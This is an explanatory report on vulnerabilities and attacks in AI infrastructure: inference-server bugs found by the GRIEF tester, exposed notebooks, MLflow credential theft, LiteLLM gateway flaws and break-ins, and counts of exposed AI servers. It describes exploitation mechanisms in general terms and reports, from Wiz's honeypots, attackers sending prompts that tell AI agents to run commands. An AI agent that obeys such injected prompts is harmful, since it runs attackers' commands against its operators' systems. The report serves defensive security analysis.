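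Wrong answers are difficult to detect automatically, because a server may answer the same prompt differently for innocent reasons, such as small rounding differences. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious schedule and finds the first token at which the new answer departs from the old one. It then compares how likely the replay made each of the two tokens:

Δ = L(new token) − L(old token)

Here L is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token in the replay. If the old token is still among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a set threshold, the two tokens were nearly tied, and GRIEF dismisses the case. If the gap is larger, rounding is an unlikely explanation, and GRIEF reports a fault in the server.

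The team tested vLLM and SGLang in eight-hour runs, using a model with only 0.5 billion parameters to speed up the tests. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed 10, and two received CVEs. The paper's table lists only 13: seven cases of corrupted state, four of severe slowdown and two crashes. The confirmed cases in the table add up to 10, so the two missing findings must be unconfirmed.

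The most serious bug, CVE-2026-7141, made a server reuse outdated parts of the key-value cache that came from another request. To measure the effect, the team gave school mathematics problems to a larger model, with 8 billion parameters. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a harmless request and ten times alongside a request that triggered the bug.

In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her own mother. The model correctly answered 87 when this request ran alone. When the trigger request ran at the same time, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The answer was fluent, the steps looked orderly, and the server reported no error.

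One user's request thus corrupted another user's answer, but the attacker did not choose the wrong answer. The team repeated the attack with three unrelated trigger texts, and the corrupted answers were bit-for-bit identical. According to the paper's overview, a victim may output a wrong value "copied from another request". This test gives little support to that description, and the wrong total of 63 is simply 48 plus 15. The experiment does not show that the bug leaked one customer's text to another.

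In a separate test on vLLM, a single client made the server nearly unusable for eight others. Before the attack, those eight typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and 3,618 of their requests received one. The attacking client then sent the same valid request repeatedly for 47 minutes, never more than one at a time. During that period, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token. Response times returned to normal once the attack stopped.

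The paper reports a 1,361-fold increase in waiting time. The median wait during the attack was 18.8 seconds, which would be an increase of about 1,550-fold, so the published figure probably uses a different average. Both figures cover only the 16 requests that got through. The ratio is also large partly because the model is tiny and normally responds very fast. The same delay would be a smaller multiple on a larger model.

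The slowdown came from competition for the CPU, not from long queues. The attacker's request created extra CPU work, and the operating system kept interrupting the one loop in vLLM that moves every customer's request forward. The GPU sat idle during these interruptions. Changing the order in which vLLM handles requests would not help, because vLLM cannot schedule anything while that loop is paused.

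GRIEF found a crash in SGLang within about two minutes. After a burst of requests for different adapters, the server's list of active adapters no longer matched the ones it had loaded, and an internal consistency check stopped the program. Each type of request was harmless when sent alone. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs showed normal operation until just before the program stopped.

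Stale caches and badly timed requests also cause errors in databases and websites, but the errors are harder to notice in a model's output. A wrong database record can often be caught by comparing it with the right one, whereas a model's answers vary even when nothing is wrong, so a plausible wrong answer attracts little attention. These faults are also harder to block from outside. A firewall can keep strangers away from a ZeroMQ socket, and a server can reject a malformed message, but the requests in these tests were all valid and came through the public interface.

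The team tested only its own servers, and commercial services may limit request rates or isolate customers from one another in ways that would prevent some of the attacks. An operator who gives each customer a separate server avoids the interference altogether but loses much of the saving from sharing.

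## Notebooks, experiment trackers and model gateways

Customers have to reach an inference server, directly or through an application. Only the people building a model use notebooks and experiment trackers, and a gateway usually needs to serve only an organisation's own applications. Operators could therefore keep these tools off the public internet, but thousands of them are on it. An intruder who gets into a notebook can reach one researcher's work, while a tracker exposes a whole team's records. A gateway may hold the keys an entire organisation uses to pay for models.

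### Notebooks

Jupyter runs a researcher's code from a web page and also offers a command line in the browser. Like Ray, it runs arbitrary code by design, so an intruder can do whatever the researcher's account can do.

Jupyter's developers added a login much earlier than Ray's did. According to Jupyter's documentation, version 4.3 of the notebook server, released in December 2016, introduced token authentication and turned it on by default. The server prints a web address containing the token at start-up. A laptop user hardly notices the token because the browser opens that address automatically, but someone using a rented server or a container has to find it in the logs.

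Some users set Jupyter's token to an empty value, which switches off the token check. Jupyter's documentation advises against this unless something else controls access. Disabling the check does little harm on a server that accepts connections only from its own machine. But if the user also binds the server to all interfaces and no firewall blocks outside connections, strangers can run code on it.

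In October 2023 the company Cado Security described a campaign against such servers and named it Qubitstrike. An intruder on Cado's honeypot opened Jupyter's terminal, looked around the machine and ran a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The script also searched for credentials to Amazon's and Google's clouds and sent them to the attacker through Telegram. Cado had planted decoy credentials and received an alert when someone tried to use them. The attackers evidently wanted the victims' cloud accounts as well as their processor time.

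Setting a token may not protect a user if the software doesn't check it on every connection. The newer Python notebook marimo had this flaw (CVE-2026-39987, disclosed in April 2026). According to the project's advisory, the notebook page and the terminal used separate WebSocket connections, and the server checked for a login on the first but not the second. For the terminal, it checked only whether the server was in the right mode and whether the operating system supported a terminal. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore get a command line, even if the operator had set a password. Version 0.23.0 added the missing check.

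Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, recorded an attack on a marimo honeypot less than ten hours after the disclosure, so weekly updates would have come too late to prevent it. No one had published a demonstration of the attack by then, so the attacker probably worked from the advisory. The attacker immediately looked for files containing credentials.

### How MLflow gave away cloud credentials

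Experiment trackers hold more than results. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* quotes a security researcher who found that exposed machine-learning tools can reveal models, training datasets, training settings and sometimes raw data. In August 2026, attackers used MLflow, an experiment tracker, to get something it did not store.

MLflow can send webhooks, which are automatic messages to a web address when something happens, such as a team registering a new version of a model. A test function sends a sample message and shows the user the reply. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* explains that, by default, MLflow's server offered the webhook functions without requiring a login. A stranger could therefore make the server send a message to an address of their choice and read the full reply, which is the most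 useful form of server-side request forgery for an attacker.

MLflow's developers already knew that webhooks were risky. Exploit Intel's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in mlflow/mlflow* describes an earlier flaw, CVE-2026-2393, in which MLflow sent webhooks to any address a logged-in user supplied, including internal ones. Version 3.10.0 added a protection, but attackers could get around it.

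MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the new flaw, CVE-2026-64849, shows why. MLflow checked only the address that the user entered. An attacker could enter the address of an ordinary website they controlled, which could reply with a redirect, an instruction to fetch a different address. MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new address. DNS rebinding, the trick used against Ray through the browser, also worked, because MLflow looked up the site's numerical address once to check it and again to send the message.

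The most valuable address to request was that of the cloud metadata service. Programs on a rented cloud machine often need credentials, for example to read files from storage, and this service provides temporary keys so that no password has to be saved on the machine. It answers only requests from the machine itself, but a forged request sent by MLflow qualifies because MLflow runs there. The keys carry whatever permissions the operator has given the machine, so if MLflow keeps its model files in cloud storage, the keys may give access to those files. Some cloud machines require an extra step before the service issues keys, which blocks many forged requests, so an exposed server did not necessarily yield credentials.

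The CVE record became public on 17 August 2026 with a severity score of 9.3. The security company watchTowr, quoted by SecurityWeek, saw attacks on cloud-hosted servers within hours of the "CVE assignment". WatchTowr presumably meant publication, since the CVE number dates from 20 July. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 19 August and gave federal agencies two weeks to fix it, compared with three days for the Ray flaw listed the same week. CISA judged that attackers could automate the exploit but would gain only partial control, which may explain the longer deadline.

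According to watchTowr, the attackers were stealing cloud credentials and other secrets. In its statements, watchTowr does not name the victims, say how many there were or describe what the attackers did with the credentials. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw, but an operator who installs it still has to find out whether someone has already taken keys.

### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway, takes requests in one standard format and translates them for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider, using the key it holds for that provider. It also issues virtual keys, which work only on the gateway, so a company can give each team its own key and spending limit without revealing the providers' keys. This is safer than copying a provider's key into dozens of applications, but it puts all the providers' keys in one place, together with a master key that controls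 the gateway.

The gateway often has other privileges. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that the gateway may have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a standard way for models to use outside tools such as databases and code repositories.

CVE-2026-42271 was in the feature for testing such connections. Some MCP tools run as programs on the gateway's own machine, so their settings include the command that starts them. When a user tested a connection, LiteLLM ran this command without checking it, so a logged-in user could run any command on that machine.

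The login requirement limited this attack to people who could log in, but CVE-2026-48710 let others bypass it on some gateways. It was a flaw in Starlette, a Python library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. Every such request carries a Host header, which names the site the sender wants. Starlette did not validate this header properly, and in affected configurations an attacker could use a malformed one to get past the login check. The request then reached the test feature, which ran the attacker's command, so the flaws together allowed remote code execution without a login.

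According to Brandefense, a security company, the first flaw scores 8.8 and the second 6.5. As with NVIDIA's Triton, neither score is in the critical range, although the two flaws combined clearly belong there. The Starlette flaw is especially easy to underrate because its harm depends on which program uses the library and what the login protects. LiteLLM fixed its own flaw in version 1.83.7, and CISA added that flaw to the KEV catalog on 8 June 2026.

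Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that Wiz tested about 3,000 gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key at all. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) gives the exact count as 294 of 3,074. On those gateways, anyone who knew the example key could exploit a flaw that requires a login, without needing the Starlette flaw.

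### What Microsoft saw

Microsoft (2026) reconstructed a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway from records of the programs that ran there. The intruder first read the settings that the gateway had received at start-up, picked out anything that looked like a key or password, and sent it to an outside server. These settings included the address and password of the gateway's database. The intruder used them to copy two tables, which could contain the providers' keys and the virtual keys issued to users.

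The intruder also prepared the machine for mining and deleted other miners' scheduled tasks. To keep access, they added their own login key to an account and gave their programs the names of ordinary system services. Fixing the original vulnerability would not have removed this access or cancelled the stolen keys.

Microsoft is confident that the intruder came in through the exposed gateway, but says only that the activity is consistent with an attack combining the two flaws. An intruder who had guessed or stolen a valid key could have left similar traces. Wiz says other researchers have linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks that combine the flaws.

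Microsoft describes two more break-ins from the same period. One involved RAGFlow, a program that lets models search an organisation's documents. The intruder altered the application so that it sent the intruder a copy of every provider key an administrator entered from then on. Replacing the keys after a suspected theft would have exposed the new ones as well. Microsoft found no miner in this case and could not determine which vulnerability had allowed the intruder to run code.

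The other intrusion was through Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The intruder probably bypassed its login, then created a workflow containing their own commands. Kestra had access to the program that managed the machine's containers, so the intruder could read other containers' settings, where operators often keep passwords. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

Some of the attackers' scripts had tidy error handling and explanatory comments, which Microsoft says are common in code written with AI. Microsoft draws no conclusion about who or what wrote the scripts, and is more cautious than Oligo was about the ShadowRay 2.0 scripts.

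Mining cryptocurrency may be the least harmful thing an intruder could do with a gateway. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a case from June, found by the security company Darktrace, in which someone mined cryptocurrency on a LiteLLM machine that also had permission to use Amazon's hosted models. The intruder may not have noticed that the machine was a gateway, or may have preferred mining because it made money sooner.

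### More holes in the gateways

Wiz's researchers found the default keys during a search for new flaws, in which they used Anthropic's Claude Code to read LiteLLM's code. They found another broken login, CVE-2026-59822. When LiteLLM could not validate a token sent to its MCP gateway, it treated the sender as an unrestricted user instead of rejecting the request. Shriki says Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of gateways. A second flaw let a logged-in user run code with full rights through a feature for writing custom safety filters.

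In October 2026, *Check Point Reports LiteLLM Flaws Enabling Admin Takeover and API Key Theft* (Ahmed, 2026) described two more flaws in LiteLLM, which a user with few privileges could use to take over an administrator's account and steal providers' API keys. *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a flaw in a competing gateway that let strangers run commands if the operator had disabled the login for its management functions.

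Later that month an attacker attacked LiteLLM's users without breaking into their gateways. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) traces the attack to a file the company had published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token that gave them control of all LiteLLM's code on GitHub. They then released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials.

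The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. As with Ray's download figures, automated systems probably account for many of these, so the number of victims is likely to be much smaller. About four and a half hours after uploading the version, the attacker was already testing which AI models could be used with stolen Amazon credentials. A strong master key and a firewall against incoming connections would not have protected an operator who installed this version.

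### Counting attacks and open servers

Wiz's August 2026 honeypot report covers 90 days of attacks on decoys running LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other AI tools. One attacker exploited LiteLLM's test feature with a script that installed a miner and then responded as a genuine MCP tool would, so that the test appeared to succeed. Others extracted the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, which required some knowledge of how LiteLLM works. They also asked the gateway which model it was connected to, probably to decide whether access was worth stealing. On the Langflow decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder named after the one Claude Code creates.

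Wiz also reports that attackers sent prompts telling AI agents to run commands, and checked whether this worked by having the commands contact a server they controlled. The evidence for this is less direct, because Wiz did not capture the prompts and reconstructed its published example from the commands that ran. Some of these attackers may instead have used an ordinary flaw in the agent software.

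Wiz does not give the total number of attempts, so its report cannot show whether attacks are becoming more frequent. A honeypot also cannot show how many real systems attackers broke into, because its owner leaves it open on purpose, and the same attack would fail against a server with a working login or the latest version of the software.

Internet scans have the opposite weakness, because they count real servers but usually do not observe attackers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a Mysterium VPN scan found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where an AI service responds). Only 2%, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, meaning the web server required credentials before passing a request on.

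Strangers could not necessarily use the other 98%. A program can show its front page to everyone and still require a key before it does any work, and a scan that checks only for authentication at the web server could miss that requirement. Some of the endpoints may also be honeypots or public demonstrations. Even a fully open server may not have had an intruder yet.

The total depends heavily on what a scanner looks for. Censys, a company that maps the internet, found more than 294,000 addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, eight times Mysterium's figure. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that Censys counted about 183,000 in October 2025. This growth is more informative than the difference from Mysterium's figure because Censys compared its own counts. Like Mysterium's figure, those counts measure whether tools are visible from the internet,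 not whether outsiders can access them.

All these companies stand to gain from alarming figures. Wiz sells software that finds exposed AI tools and detects attacks on them. Mysterium sells private network connections, which can keep a service off the open internet. Their interest may influence which number they put in the headline, but it is no reason to reject the counts.

Testing access gives firmer results. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered without asking for a login. Intruder sees a rising trend because Cisco found 18% in September 2025, but Cisco's figure was a share of all exposed servers, while Intruder counted only those that listed a model. Wiz ran a similar test on LiteLLM gateways and found a lower share, 9.6%, although an open gateway can expose far more than an open Ollama server. A reply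 to "Hello" proves that a stranger could have used the model, but finding out whether a stranger did would require the server's own records.
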